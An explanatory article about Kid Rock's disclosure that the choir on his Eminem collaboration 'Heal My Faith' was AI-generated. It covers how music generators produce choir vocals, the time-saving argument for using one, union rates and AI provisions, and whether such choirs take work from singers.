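# Kid Rock's AI-generated choir on "Heal My Faith", his song with Eminem

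## The song and what Kid Rock disclosed

"Heal My Faith" is a gospel song by the American musician Kid Rock, with a verse by the rapper Eminem. It appears on Kid Rock's Christian album *Halfway 2 Jesus*, released on 17 October 2026. Kid Rock has said he used artificial intelligence to generate the song's choir vocals. He explained the decision on the American television talk show *Real Time with Bill Maher* on 30 October, and news outlets reported it in the first days of November.

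Kid Rock began in the Detroit hip-hop scene and released his first album, *Grits Sandwiches for Breakfast*, in 1990. He became a star with *Devil Without a Cause* (1998), which sold 14 million copies, and has since moved between rap rock and country. According to Baldin (2026), in *Kid Rock releases lyric video for new single "Heal My Faith"*, he taught himself music, can play every instrument in his backing band and has produced all but two of his albums. A choir is one of the few parts of a record that he could not easily perform alone.

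Eminem, another Detroit rapper, was little known for most of the 1990s and became one of the most famous rappers in the world after *The Slim Shady LP* (1999). *Eminem and Kid Rock's Relationship, Explained* (Sanfiorenzo, 2026) dates their first meeting to 1990, when Eminem turned up at a record-shop event for Kid Rock's debut album and challenged him to a rap battle. Kid Rock says they have been friends for about 40 years, which is slightly too long by that date. Years after they met, while both were finishing albums in the same Los Angeles studio, Kid Rock added turntable scratches to Eminem's "My Fault" and Eminem rapped on Kid Rock's "Fuck Off".

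Kid Rock is a well-known supporter of President Trump and Eminem is a well-known critic, so most of the early attention went to their collaboration. On 29 October, the day before the broadcast, IBTimes UK's *Eminem Called 'Spineless' Over MAGA Star Kid Rock Collaboration* (2026) still focused on the argument over the two working together, and on the song reaching Billboard's Christian chart but missing the Hot 100, the main American singles chart.

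### Music generators, prompts and session singers

A music generator is software that produces recorded music, including singing, from a written description, called a prompt, or from a recording that the user uploads. The prompt might give a style, a mood, a kind of voice or the words to sing. A producer can put the resulting audio straight into a song. Kid Rock has named one music generator, Suno, in connection with this album.

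The country singer Joe Nichols described an ordinary use of Suno in an interview covered in Saving Country Music's *Joe Nichols Reveals How Nashville Is Using New AI Tools*. Some songwriters had written a catchy song as a joke. They ran it through Suno with prompts to hear how it might sound, then sent Nichols the result. He replied that it was too pop, but he kept humming the melody and eventually recorded a more country version, "Say La V", which came out in July 2026. The generated recording served as a demo for Nichols, whereas the generated voices on "Heal My Faith" are part of the released record.

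Traditionally, a producer who wants a choir on a record brings singers into a studio. The producer can book an existing choir or form one from session singers, who are paid to perform on other people's recordings. A generated choir consists of vocals that a music generator has produced, with no singers performing them for the song.

### From "another tool" to the broadcast

Kid Rock had been talking about AI in public for nearly a year before the album appeared. In November 2025 the science and technology channel Core Memory ran a challenge to make a believable country song with AI and brought him in as a sort of judge. Baldin (2025), in *Kid Rock doesn't mind if you generate an AI song*, reported on 18 November that Kid Rock rated the finished track "average" but did not object to the method. He said that if a stranger used AI to imitate his voice and came up with a good song, he would perform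 it live and give its maker a share. He called AI "another tool" and compared it to a nail gun. He was talking about AI in general and other people's use of it, not yet about a record of his own.

He had been planning a gospel record for longer than that. In early 2025, also as a guest on *Real Time*, he told Maher that he was in the "early beginnings" of one with the producer Rick Rubin, according to Whiskey Riff's *Kid Rock Says He's Working On A Gospel Record With Rick Rubin* (2025). The two had previously worked together on Kid Rock's country album *Born Free*.

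Kid Rock formally announced two albums on 19 August 2026, in a video of about three and a half minutes. The first was to be a Christian record, due in the fall. ArtistDirect's *Kid Rock Announces Two New Albums, Including Christian-Themed Record* (2026), citing the Detroit News, reports that the record had already reached mastering, the last technical stage, in which an engineer prepares finished mixes for release. But Kid Rock was still changing which guest appeared on which song in October, so either he reopened finished tracks or "mastering" was a loose word for an album that was nearly done. The mastering report therefore does not establish when he made the choir.

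On 1 October, Kid Rock posted a 17-song track list that placed Eminem on "7 Sins", as Lavin reported the next day in *Eminem and Kid Rock Prioritize Friendship Over Politics on New Track*. In a video on 14 October, three days before "Heal My Faith" came out, Kid Rock announced that Eminem would appear on that song instead and that Lil Wayne would take his place on "7 Sins". Martinez (2026), in *Kid Rock Moves Eminem Collab From "7 Sins" to "Heal My Faith"*, quotes him in the same video praising the guests, musicians, songwriters and engineers who had made the album with him. Baldin attributes the late switch to Eminem and adds that Chuck D of Public Enemy turned down the vacant place on "7 Sins" before Lil Wayne accepted it.

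The first disclosure about the choir came that same week, in an interview Kid Rock gave to the music magazine *Billboard*. IBTimes UK's *Kid Rock Says He Used AI on Upcoming Album 'Halfway 2 Jesus'* (2026) reported on 16 October that he had used Suno to create choir and orchestral passages, and had recorded most of the album with Nashville musicians. He said the software had helped him realise his ideas but had not written the songs, and defended it as another tool, in the same words he had used the previous November. The reported comments were about the album as a whole. The album came out on 17 October, along with a lyric video for "Heal My Faith" that runs a little over four minutes.

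The second disclosure was the one that spread widely. *Kid Rock Admits He Used AI on New Eminem Collaboration* (Galiher, 2026) describes the *Real Time* exchange in detail, with quotations. Maher raised the subject, saying that software could now produce a Kid Rock song that was hard to tell from a real one. Kid Rock said that he had some hesitation about AI, then that he had used it to generate the choir vocals on "Heal My Faith", and described how he had prompted it for Southern Gospel singers. Maher objected that choir singers had lost work as a result. Kid Rock replied with a question about drum machines and went on to say that AI needs regulation.

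Kid Rock used an AI choir because the singers he wanted were unavailable and he wanted to save time, according to IBTimes UK's *Kid Rock Confirms Using AI Choir In Eminem Track* (2026). The passages that Galiher quotes concern only the second reason, so it is better supported than the first.

Kid Rock named "Heal My Faith" as a song with an AI-generated choir on television on 30 October, though most people learned of it from articles published on 2 and 3 November. He had told *Billboard* before the album's release that it contained generated choir passages, and IBTimes UK had reported this two weeks before the broadcast. On television he added only the name of a song, the one with the album's most famous guest. Galiher's headline, which describes the disclosure as an admission, and Anderson (2026), *Kid Rock Fesses Up To Using AI In Song With Eminem*, give the mistaken impression that he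 had kept the use of AI quiet. "Confirms", the verb in IBTimes UK's headline of 3 November, is the fairest of the three descriptions.

The summary of Anderson's article also differs from the other reports in describing Kid Rock as using AI to produce the "chorus" rather than the "choir". In older and more formal English, both words can mean a large group of singers, but in popular music a chorus is the part of a song repeated after each verse. A reader who takes the word in that sense will conclude that AI made the central part of "Heal My Faith", perhaps including its melody and lyrics. Galiher quotes Kid Rock talking about getting a choir, and Kid Rock told *Billboard* that the software did not write the songs. The generated choir may well sing during the chorus, as choirs on pop records often do, but that would not mean that AI wrote it.

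### What remains unknown

Kid Rock said on television that "Heal My Faith" contains AI-generated choir vocals. He had little to gain by making this up, so it is about as well established as it can be without the studio files. Several other assumptions about the song are less certain.

Suno probably made the choir on "Heal My Faith". Kid Rock named Suno as the source of choir passages on the album, and this song is on that album and has a generated choir. But he may have used more than one generator, and Galiher doesn't name any software in describing the *Real Time* exchange. Suno's role in this song is therefore a reasonable inference, and any argument about whose recordings lie behind these voices depends on that inference being correct.

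It is also unclear how much of the choir is generated. "Choir vocals" could mean that the software supplied every voice throughout, that Kid Rock kept only a few generated phrases, or that he blended generated voices with real backing singers. His description of prompting for Southern Gospel singers fits a choir made from scratch better than one made by lightly thickening existing voices. But that account covers only how he began and doesn't show what he kept in the final mix.

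It is unknown whether Eminem had any part in the decision to use a generated choir. Stereogum's *Eminem Defends New Kid Rock Collaboration* (2026) reproduces a message he posted about the song on the day of release, which was about making music with an old friend and did not mention the choir. It is unclear whether he has commented on the generated vocals since. He could have read about generated choirs on the album by 16 October, when the *Billboard* interview was already in the news, but that doesn't establish what he knew when he recorded his verse. Kid Rock may have added the choir before or after Eminem joined the song. Headlines that pair "AI" with "Eminem" can suggest that the software was involved in his rapping, but Kid Rock has not claimed that.

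The song is billed as Kid Rock featuring Eminem, and Kid Rock singles out Eminem among his guests in the album's foreword. It is not established how the detailed credits describe the choir. They might name Suno, list some backing singers, or leave the choir out. This is the most important gap to fill, because a full list of performers should name any session singers and so would help settle how much of the choir is human.

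## How a music generator produces choir vocals

Long before Suno existed, producers could add a choir to a record without hiring one. The Mellotron, a keyboard instrument first sold in England in the early 1960s, has a strip of magnetic tape for each key. Pressing a key pulls its tape past a playback head for up to about eight seconds, so a musician can play chords of recorded voices. Sampled choir libraries later did the same on computers. Singers record vowels, and sometimes consonants, at many pitches and volumes, and the software plays whichever recording fits each note. Both methods play back performances that singers recorded for the purpose.

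A music generator is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Its developer sets those numbers by running the network on a large collection of recordings, called training data, and gradually correcting its errors. The singers on those recordings may not have sung for that purpose, and whether a developer may use the recordings is a separate legal question. After training, the network computes a new recording instead of looking one up.

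### Turning sound into tokens

A digital recording contains tens of thousands of numbers for every second of sound, far too many to predict one by one over a whole song. Most music generators therefore work on a compressed version, according to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026). They use an audio codec, which consists of an encoder that compresses the recording and a decoder that turns the compressed version back into sound. The generator only has to produce new material in the compressed form.

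MusicGen, a music generator that Meta published in 2023, is old by now, but its developers gave all the figures needed for a worked example. *Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (Copet, Kreuk and colleagues, 2023) describes its codec, which works on audio with 32,000 samples per second. The codec produces one frame for every 640 samples, or 32,000 ÷ 640 = 50 frames per second. Four tokens describe each frame. Each token is a number that points to an entry in a table called a codebook, and each of the four codebooks has 2,048 entries.

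The four tokens are successive corrections. The encoder converts a frame into a list of numbers, and the first token points to the closest entry in the first codebook. The codec subtracts that entry, finds the closest match for the remainder in the second codebook, and continues in the same way through the other two. With r₀ for the encoded frame and c_q for the entry chosen from codebook q, each step is:

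r_q = r_(q−1) − c_q

If the sound were the number 7.38, the first codebook might supply 7, the second 0.4 and the third −0.02. The first token carries most of the sound, and the later ones add detail.

For a 20-second choir passage, the arithmetic is:

- 20 seconds × 50 frames per second = 1,000 frames
- 1,000 frames × 4 tokens per frame = 4,000 tokens

The original passage has 640,000 samples. Each token has 2,048 (2^11) possible values, so it takes 11 bits, and the whole passage fits into 44,000 bits, or 5.5 kilobytes. As uncompressed 16-bit audio, it would take about 230 times as much space.

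These totals would be the same for one singer or forty, because the codec encodes the combined sound and has no separate tokens for each voice. MusicGen is used here only to illustrate the arithmetic. It would be a poor choice for an actual choir because it accepts a description or a melody but no lyrics, and roughly 390,000 of its 400,000 training tracks were instrumental.

### Predicting tokens or removing noise

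MusicGen is a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, applied to audio tokens instead of words. In training, it estimates how likely each possible next token is, and the developers adjust it to give a higher probability to the token in the real recording. To make new music, the software picks a token at random from the 250 most probable, favouring those with higher probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Because the choice is random, the same prompt produces a different result each time.

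MusicGen predicts one token from each codebook at every step, so it needs only about a quarter of the 4,000 steps it would take to predict the tokens one after another. The second codebook runs one step behind the first, the third two steps behind and the fourth three, so our 20-second passage takes 1,000 + 3 = 1,003 steps. Because of the delay, the network already has a frame's first token when it predicts the correction to it. To test how much this matters, Copet and colleagues asked listeners to rate the quality of generated clips from 1 to 100. The delayed and one-at-a-time methods both scored 79.7, while predicting all four tokens of a frame at once, with no delay, scored 72.2.

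The main alternative to predicting tokens is diffusion. It usually works on a compressed recording made of continuous values, known as a latent, instead of entries from a codebook. In training, the developer mixes the latent h₀ with random noise ε:

h_t = α_t h₀ + σ_t ε

Here α_t and σ_t set the proportions of music and noise, and the network learns to estimate the noise in the mixture. To generate a choir, the software starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each step until a plausible latent remains. Each step refines the whole passage at once. Flow matching, a related method, trains the network to estimate the direction from noise towards music. With either method, a decoder converts the finished latent into sound.

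### How the prompt and lyrics take effect

A separate network, the text encoder, converts a prompt such as "Southern gospel choir" into numbers that the generator receives as it works. This alone tends to have a weak effect, so many systems exaggerate it with a technique called classifier-free guidance. During training, the developers leave out the description at random, one time in five for MusicGen, so that the network learns to make predictions both with and without it. When generating, the software computes both and combines them:

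guided score = score without prompt + w × (score with prompt − score without prompt)

MusicGen uses a guidance weight of w = 3. If a token scores 1.0 without the prompt and 1.5 with it, its guided score is 1.0 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. Raising w brings the music closer to the prompt but makes the results less varied.

Lyrics are harder because each syllable must fall at the right moment and on the right note. Some token models put the lyrics in the same sequence as the audio tokens. Models that refine a whole song at once either take the timing as input or have to infer it. Both kinds can produce wrong or invented words. A choir that holds an "ooh" or repeats one line gives the software fewer chances to make these mistakes than a lead vocal does.

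### Newer song models

Models published since 2025 can generate complete songs with lyrics, and many of them handle vocals separately from the instruments. YuE, an open model from 2025, predicts separate tracks of tokens for the vocals and the accompaniment, in songs of up to five minutes. *LeVo 2* (2026), the paper on the successor to the 2025 model LeVo, describes a language model that plans the full mix as well as these two tracks, before a diffusion decoder produces the audio. A separate vocal track is useful to a producer who only wants the voices, but it wouldn't separate a choir from a lead singer, since both count as vocals.

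DiffRhythm (2025) uses flow matching, without tokens. It takes only seconds to generate an entire song of up to 4 minutes 45 seconds. DiffRhythm 2 generates the song in blocks, each conditioned on the ones before, and learns to align the lyrics with the music without timing labels.

Several of the 2026 systems combine the two approaches, using a language model to plan the song and a diffusion or flow-matching model, the renderer, to make the sound. The original ACE-Step was a flow-matching model, and version 1.5 added a planner. According to *Ghost in the Encoder* (2026), the renderer in version 1.5 receives the description and the lyrics through separate encoders, plus a third for vocal or instrumental colour if the user supplies a reference recording. YuE2, released in September 2026, first generates a musical score that the user can edit, then renders it as 48 kHz stereo audio. In principle,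 a producer could fix a wrong note in the choir's harmony before rendering the audio.

A plan can lose part of the prompt, though. If the planner's tokens capture "choir" but not "Southern gospel", a renderer that receives only those tokens can't recover the missing style. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) addresses this by giving the renderer the original description and lyrics along with the plan. It also alters some tokens during training to prepare the renderer for plans that contain errors. *High-Fidelity Song Generation with Joint Discrete and Continuous Modeling* (2026) instead pairs the tokens with continuous values, which can hold detail that a limited codebook leaves out.

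Many developers also train their models on preferences. A listener, or software that imitates a listener's judgement, picks the better of two outputs, and the developers adjust the model towards the preferred kind. Modrzejewski and colleagues compare 25 song systems from 2025 and 2026, and the developers of 11 report this kind of training. It suits singing because listeners easily notice an unsteady voice, which would be hard to define in a formula. A possible drawback is that the outputs become more alike.

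### What Suno has published

Suno may work differently from these models. Modrzejewski and colleagues list the architecture of every version from v3 (March 2024) to v6 (September 2026) as undisclosed. Suno has not released the models, so outside researchers can't inspect them. They probably compress audio in some way, since almost all published systems do, but no public evidence shows whether they predict tokens, remove noise or do both.

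Suno says v6 accepts audio, images and video as references, and lets users edit songs and separate them into parts.

### Why a choir differs from one voice

A choir's sound comes from small differences between its singers. Thirty identical copies of one voice, played together, would just sound like a louder singer. If one alto sings an A at 440 Hz and her neighbour is 10 cents (a tenth of a semitone) sharp, at about 442.5 Hz, their combined sound gets louder and softer about 2.5 times a second. With thirty singers, each with a slightly different pitch and vibrato, these fluctuations overlap and listeners hear a shimmer.

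Timing and vowels vary too. Thirty singers reach the "s" at the end of a word at different times, and each forms an "ah" with a differently shaped mouth and throat. The room adds more variation. If one singer stands two metres further from the microphone than another, their voice arrives about 6 milliseconds later, and every voice also reflects off the walls and ceiling into the microphone.

Choir libraries can capture all of this by recording a group in a room. The music generators described above must reproduce the combined sound, which they do without modelling individual singers. Heavy compression may be a particular problem because the later codebooks carry fine detail, including the slight irregularities that distinguish a choir from a synthesizer. Stereo also matters because people expect a choir to sound wide. Copet and colleagues made a stereo version of MusicGen that uses eight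 tokens per frame instead of four, so our 20-second passage would take 8,000 tokens. Listeners rated the best stereo variant 86.7 out of 100 and mono 85.0, a difference within the margin of error.

Listening tests of these systems provide little evidence about choirs. The main MusicGen comparison used only 40 instrumental samples. At least five people rated each clip, and MusicGen scored 84.8 for quality against 80.5 for MusicLM, an earlier system from Google. The evaluation in *High-Fidelity Song Generation with Joint Discrete and Continuous Modeling* is more relevant because it used songs. Five music experts rated ten matched groups of songs from 1 to 5 on sound quality and musicality. But they judged each song as a whole, and a song can score well with an unconvincing choir in the background. In a better test, listeners would hear isolated choir passages, some generated and some sung,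 with the same notes and words.

### Putting a generated choir into a human recording

Kid Rock's workflow is unknown beyond the prompt that Galiher mentions. The following example shows how a producer could generate choir vocals with Suno in late 2026, but Kid Rock may have made the choir on "Heal My Faith" differently.

A producer might need a choir behind the last chorus of a finished song in G major at 72 beats per minute. The producer could type a prompt, such as "Southern gospel choir, mixed voices, slow, no lead singer", and paste in the lyrics, but the result might have the wrong chords. Uploading the song is likely to work better. Suno Studio, an editing program that Suno (2025) introduced for subscribers to its Premier plan, can generate vocals to go with uploaded audio. The producer would make several versions and keep the best, or join good phrases from different ones.

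If the choir comes with instruments, the user then removes them by extracting the vocal stem. A stem is one separated part of a recording, such as the vocals or the drums. Suno's *How do I get stems?* describes an automatic split into as many as 12 stems, available on the Pro and Premier plans for 50 credits, the units Suno uses to charge for its service. Suno's *Advanced Stem Separation* describes two more modes. One extracts a single instrument or vocal and also returns the rest of the recording, for 20 credits in total. The other lets the user choose from nearly 100 instruments.

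Stem extraction can only estimate which sounds belong to which stem. An organ and a choir share many frequencies, so traces of organ can remain in the vocals, or parts of the voices can go missing. Prompting for an unaccompanied choir avoids most of these errors. A lead singer is a bigger problem, because a basic split into vocals and instrumental would leave that voice in the same stem as the choir.

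The producer then matches the choir to the song's tempo and key. Studio has controls for tempo and pitch. According to Whittaker's *Suno Studio Beginner's Guide (Official)*, a summary of Suno's video tutorial, Studio also detects the first beat of each bar and snaps clips to a musical grid. If the choir came out at 75 beats per minute, the producer would slow it to 72 by making it about 4% longer (75 ÷ 72 ≈ 1.04), a change few listeners would notice. If it came out in F, the producer would raise it by two semitones, which multiplies every frequency by 2^(2/12), or about 1.12. Raising it much further can make the singers sound childlike, because simple pitch-shifting also raises the resonances that make a voice sound adult.

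Producers can export the stems to mix them in another program. Suno's *How to use* lists MP3 and WAV downloads, including tempo-locked WAVs. The producer then sets the choir's volume, cuts low frequencies that clash with the bass and adds reverberation so that the choir and the band seem to share a room. The generated choir may already have its own reverberation, which is hard to remove.

A generated choir usually comes as a single mix, so a producer can't easily turn down the tenors or bring up the altos, as they could with a real choir recorded through several microphones. If the tenors are too loud, the practical fix is to generate another version. The producer could also layer two versions for a bigger sound, or hire a few session singers to reinforce the top line.

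## The case that a generated choir is a tool that saves time

Kid Rock's main argument for the generated choir is that it saved him time. "I'm an impatient guy," he told Maher in an exchange that Galiher quotes, adding that he now looks at everything in life in terms of time. He said the money for a choir was not the issue, which is easy to believe, since he has sold more than 35 million albums, according to ArtistDirect.

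The strongest version of this argument is that the choir is a supporting part in "Heal My Faith", a song that people wrote and whose main parts Kid Rock and Eminem perform. Kid Rock recorded most of the album with Nashville musicians, so he had not replaced his band with software. He already had an idea of how the choir should sound. A music generator could give him a version in minutes, and he could reject versions until one matched his idea. On this view, booking a choir would have taken longer without making the song any more his own.

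### The nail gun comparison

He had made a more general version of this argument in November 2025, when Core Memory asked him about AI in music. "You can pound in a nail with a rock if you want," he said, or you can get a nail gun. Baldin also quotes him saying that nobody is going to stop the technology, so people should work out how to use it. This second point is weaker, because a technology can be unstoppable and still have bad uses. But Kid Rock also thought songwriters, and maybe artists, might need legislation to protect them.

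The nail gun is a good comparison in that slow work has no special merit. But a nail gun doesn't affect the design of a house, while a music generator given a short prompt determines the harmony, the phrasing and the character of the voices, which a choir's arranger, director and singers would otherwise decide. So the comparison works best if Kid Rock gave the software a melody and words and knew what harmony he wanted, and much less well if he typed a description and picked a result he liked. He has said that the software realised his ideas and did not write the songs, but a choir arrangement can contain many ideas that nobody would count as songwriting.

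In RealClearBooks' *A.I. Panic Hits Music City* (2026), a Nashville songwriter describes uploading a rough demo and lyrics to Suno and asking for a faithful cover. The results included a new minor chord in the bridge, a final chorus moved up an octave and a change to the background vocals at the end. The songwriter was pleased and compared these to ideas that a top producer might charge for. The software did some of a producer's job even though the song was already written.

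Some critics dislike the comparison for another reason. MetalSucks' *Kid Rock’s on the Wrong Side of History Again* complains of "AI slop" clogging up the music industry. That is a fair worry about the country song Kid Rock was judging for Core Memory, since people can now make a great many such songs with little effort. It applies less to a choir on an album that took him months to make.

### How other musicians use it

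Joe Nichols, whose writers used Suno for the "Say La V" demo, thinks such use of AI is common in Nashville and that many artists hide it. *They're Lying Through Their Teeth* (Piner, 2026) quotes him calling their denials lies. His three decades in country music give his impression some weight, but he named nobody and gave no numbers. In the fuller quotation in Saving Country Music, he also acknowledged that some of these artists may define AI more narrowly, or may not know that someone used it on their songs.

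Nichols talks about saving time much as Kid Rock does. Asked how Suno differs from Auto-Tune, the software that corrects a singer's pitch, he said he doesn't view them much differently. But he uses Suno for less than Kid Rock did, who had it build a part and used its singers. Nichols only puts songs he has written into Suno to hear whether they come out as, say, bluesy gospel or bluegrass. He doesn't want it "building anything" for him, and he doesn't use its singers, whom he considers impossible to match.

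Nichols's reason applies most strongly to a lead vocal, because fans buy tickets to hear that voice and he would have to reproduce it on stage. The problem is milder for a backing choir. Kid Rock can sing "Heal My Faith" live, but he will need to hire singers, play a recording of the generated choir or leave the choir out.

The songwriter in the RealClearBooks essay kept the band Suno generated, muted the generated vocal, and recorded a new lead vocal. Kid Rock instead kept human musicians for most of the album and generated a choir. Nichols, Kid Rock and the songwriter all kept the lead vocal for themselves, but they disagree about which other parts a musician can hand over to AI.

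Other established artists have taken firmer positions, mostly about performers who are entirely AI-generated. The hip-hop producer Timbaland launched a company in June 2025 to promote TaTa, an AI-generated singer made with Suno. He was already an adviser to Suno, so he had a stake in the technology. That September, the R&B singer Kehlani condemned a record deal for Xania Monet, another AI-generated singer. In country music, FOX News Radio's *Country Star John Rich on AI* (2026) presents Rich, half of the duo Big & Rich, as part of a fight to save "real music". Rich, like Kid Rock, is a prominent Trump supporter, so the disagreement over AI doesn't follow the political lines that dominated coverage of the Eminem collaboration.

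### What hiring a choir involves

A producer who wants a choir usually starts with a vocal contractor, who chooses and books the singers. Someone must also arrange the parts. In gospel, a director often teaches each part by ear, so the choir may not need a full written score. The producer books a studio with a large enough room, the singers rehearse and record, and an engineer edits the takes and mixes them into the song.

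Recording with union singers adds some paperwork. According to *Sound Recordings*, by the American performers' union SAG-AFTRA, a company must have signed the union's agreement before anyone hires the union's members. More than 600 companies have, including the three major labels. A company that hasn't must send in an information sheet, wait for a union representative to review it and then sign a letter. During the session, someone has to track hours and overdubs and collect tax forms. The singers' pay is due within 21 days.

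Union scale depends on the size of the group. For 9 to 16 singers, SAG-AFTRA's *2021 - 2026 Sound Recordings Code Rates* lists $110 each for most of 2026, rising to $113.25 on 31 December. Each singer earns that rate per hour or per "side", whichever comes to more, and groups get at least two hours, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Sound Recordings Code*, a summary of the 2025 terms. A side is one recorded pass through a song of up to 4 minutes 30 seconds, and every overdub is another side. The lyric video for "Heal My Faith" lasts 4:19, according to Baldin's page, so each pass would probably count as one side.

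Suppose Kid Rock had hired 12 singers for two hours and recorded them twice, to make the choir sound bigger:

- Singers: 12 × 2 × $110 = $2,640
- Contractor: 2 × $81.50 = $163
- Health and retirement contributions: 13.5% of $2,803 = $378
- Total: $3,181

This assumes that his label has signed the agreement, that everyone works for scale, that the 2025 counting rules still apply, and that the contributions cover the contractor's fee too. Sought-after singers can charge more. A third pass would bring the total to $4,772, even if the singers finished it within the two hours.

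The arranger, studio and engineer are extra. If they doubled the bill, it would be about $6,400, which is still a small expense for a star's album. Money mattered much more to the songwriter in the RealClearBooks essay, who paid $15 for a Suno subscription. Making an equally polished demo with professionals would once have cost thousands of dollars and taken a couple of days. Most people who generate a choir probably have budgets closer to the songwriter's than to Kid Rock's.

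### How much time it saves

The singing would take an afternoon, but most of the delay would come from finding a date that suits the contractor, the singers and the studio. As a rough guess, a well-connected producer in Nashville could have a finished choir in one or two weeks, or in a few days if everyone were free. Suno can return a first version in minutes.

A first version is rarely good enough, however. One of the songwriter's early attempts had a superb singer but a "hideous" drum sound that came in on the second verse. Other versions had discordant moments or fell flat emotionally. The songwriter needed many attempts to get two good versions, then combined them. A choir without a band should be easier, but Kid Rock would still have had to listen to the results and choose, which might take an hour or a whole day.

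So the software clearly reduces the wait, but it may not save much of Kid Rock's own time, which he seemed to mean when he asked, "How much time do I have?" In a real session, a contractor, an arranger and an engineer would do nearly all the work. He would have to explain what he wanted, approve the result and perhaps spend two hours in the studio, and he might have spent as long on the prompts.

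The wait would matter most if he had a deadline. According to Whiskey Riff, he was already working on a gospel record more than 19 months before *Halfway 2 Jesus* came out. If this was the same project, he had plenty of time to book a choir, unless he decided on one only in the last weeks, perhaps after moving Eminem to the song. Kid Rock hasn't said when he decided.

### The alternatives

The other reason IBTimes UK reported was that the singers he wanted were unavailable. That explains why he looked elsewhere, but it doesn't show that he couldn't get a choir, since he was working with musicians in a city full of professional singers. It also wouldn't explain the orchestral passages he made with Suno for the same album, whereas impatience would explain both those passages and the choir.

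The simplest alternative was to wait for his preferred singers. That might have delayed an album he had promised for the fall, although he could have released the song without a choir and added one to a later version. He could also have hired different singers, or layered several recordings of a small group. The table compares some of these options, using the same assumptions as before.

| Singers | Passes | Layered voices | Cost at 2026 scale |
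|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 12 | $2,196 |
| 12 | 2 | 24 | $3,181 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | $4,392 |
| 30 | 2 | 60 | $5,823 |

Layering recordings of a few singers is a cheap way to get a small choir. For a larger choir, it can cost more than hiring extra people, because union rules count every pass and set a higher rate for singers in small groups. It also sounds less varied, because even 24 layers of four singers contain only four different voices. But four singers are easier to book than twelve. A quartet would also suit the style, since Kid Rock said he had prompted for Southern Gospel singers, and in the music business "Southern gospel" usually refers to a tradition of quartets and family groups.

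A sampled choir would have been about as quick to start as Suno, and it needs no booking. It works well for held vowels, so it was a serious option if Kid Rock only wanted "oohs" and "aahs". Making it sing a line of lyrics convincingly takes patient programming, and the looseness of gospel phrasing is even harder to reproduce, so Suno had a real advantage if he wanted words.

He could also have generated a choir as a demo and then hired people to sing it. The writers of "Say La V" used Suno this way, and the RealClearBooks essay mentions a touring guitarist whose client sent him an AI guitar track as a reference. A generated demo would have shown the singers what Kid Rock wanted and saved most of the arranging. He would still have had to book them, so this wouldn't suit someone who wanted the choir that day, but anyone who could wait a week or two would get a human choir with most of the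 convenience.

### The Beatles' choir

Maher answered the time argument by saying that when the Beatles used a choir, they had to go and get one. He didn't name a song in the exchange Galiher quotes, but "I Am the Walrus" is a good test of his point. On 27 September 1967, sixteen members of the Mike Sammes Singers, a British group of session singers, came to EMI's studios in Abbey Road to add voices to the song. The producer George Martin had written their parts, which included laughs, whoops and the chant "everybody's got one". An orchestral session for the song took place the same day.

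Maher was right that the Beatles needed people for this. They had already used a Mellotron for the flutes on "Strawberry Fields Forever", but it could not sing new words. The session also suggests that hiring a choir can be quick, at least for a band with a producer who can write the parts and an existing group to call. Sixteen singers for two hours would cost about $4,180 at 2026 scale.

But the Beatles hired singers partly because they had no alternative, and that doesn't oblige later musicians to do the same. They were also glad to use machines that saved effort. In 1966 Ken Townsend, an engineer at EMI, invented artificial double tracking, which uses tape machines to make one vocal sound like two. Before that, singers had to record the same part twice, which John Lennon hated. Kid Rock could fairly cite Townsend's invention as a time-saving tool used on some of the most admired records.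 Unlike a generated choir, though, it copied a voice that Lennon had just recorded for his own song.

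## Whether generated choirs take work from singers

Maher objected on *Real Time* that there are a lot of people in a choir and "we put them all out of work". Kid Rock replied, in the exchange Galiher quotes, "Did we put drummers out of work when the drum machine was invented?" He seems to have expected the answer no, but he then granted that AI is "something different", so he evidently saw limits to the comparison.

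No singer, choir or union appears to have responded publicly to "Heal My Faith". If any singers would have been hired for the song, they probably don't know it. The singers' case therefore has to come from what their unions have said and negotiated about AI in general.

### What the unions want

SAG-AFTRA's contract with the major labels already covers something close to this case. An appendix, the *Artificial Intelligence Agreement*, has a clause on "synthetic voices", which generative AI produces without a singer in a recording session and which give the impression of a real but unidentifiable person. When a label uses them "in place of Artists who would have been engaged" on a recording that American copyright law protects, it owes the same streaming payments as for human singers. According to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for Sound Recordings* (2025), the money goes to a shared fund, the Sound Recordings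 Distribution Fund.

This gives singers as a group some income, but the label still saves the session fees, which would have been $220 per singer for the 12-singer choir costed earlier. The definition also refers to the impression of "an individual Artist", so a label could argue that it doesn't cover a choir, in which no one voice stands out. The clause binds only companies that have signed the contract, and it is unclear whether Kid Rock's label has.

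The same agreement lets labels keep using older technology, including Auto-Tune and software that multiplies parts of a recording. The clause covers only recordings where nobody sings, so a producer can still copy four singers until they sound like twenty, although that also means hiring fewer people.

The contract expires on 31 December 2026, and SAG-AFTRA may ask for more next time. It got more from the film and television studios this year, in a deal that members ratified in June with 91% of the vote, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* describes a memorandum in which producers say they don't intend to give human roles to synthetic performers unless doing so adds "significant additional value" to the film. If record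 labels accepted a similar rule, a music producer's impatience would hardly justify using a generated choir.

The American Federation of Musicians (AFM) mainly represents instrumentalists, but it also has a stake in this album because Kid Rock used Suno for orchestral passages as well as the choir. On 20 October 2026, three days after "Heal My Faith" came out, the union launched a campaign called "Human Made, Human Paid", aimed at the major labels. It demands consent, credit and compensation when labels license recordings to AI companies (Houghton, 2026, *AFM launches 'Human Made, Human Paid' AI Music Campaign*). The union says it is not against the technology. Will Wells, a composer and member, said musicians just want to be sure "that people can have a viable career".

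The AFM petition *Stop A.I. Theft* (Follett) gives preventing the displacement of musicians as a reason for these protections, but the demands would do that only indirectly. A musician who played on thousands of old recordings could receive a share of the licensing money, while a singer just starting out has few recordings to license and would still lose the bookings. *Musicians Take On A.I* (Elsila, 2026) reports that the chant at the union's March rally in Times Square was "If A.I. learns, we should earn!" This is a demand for payment for training, which a producer could meet in full without ever hiring a choir.

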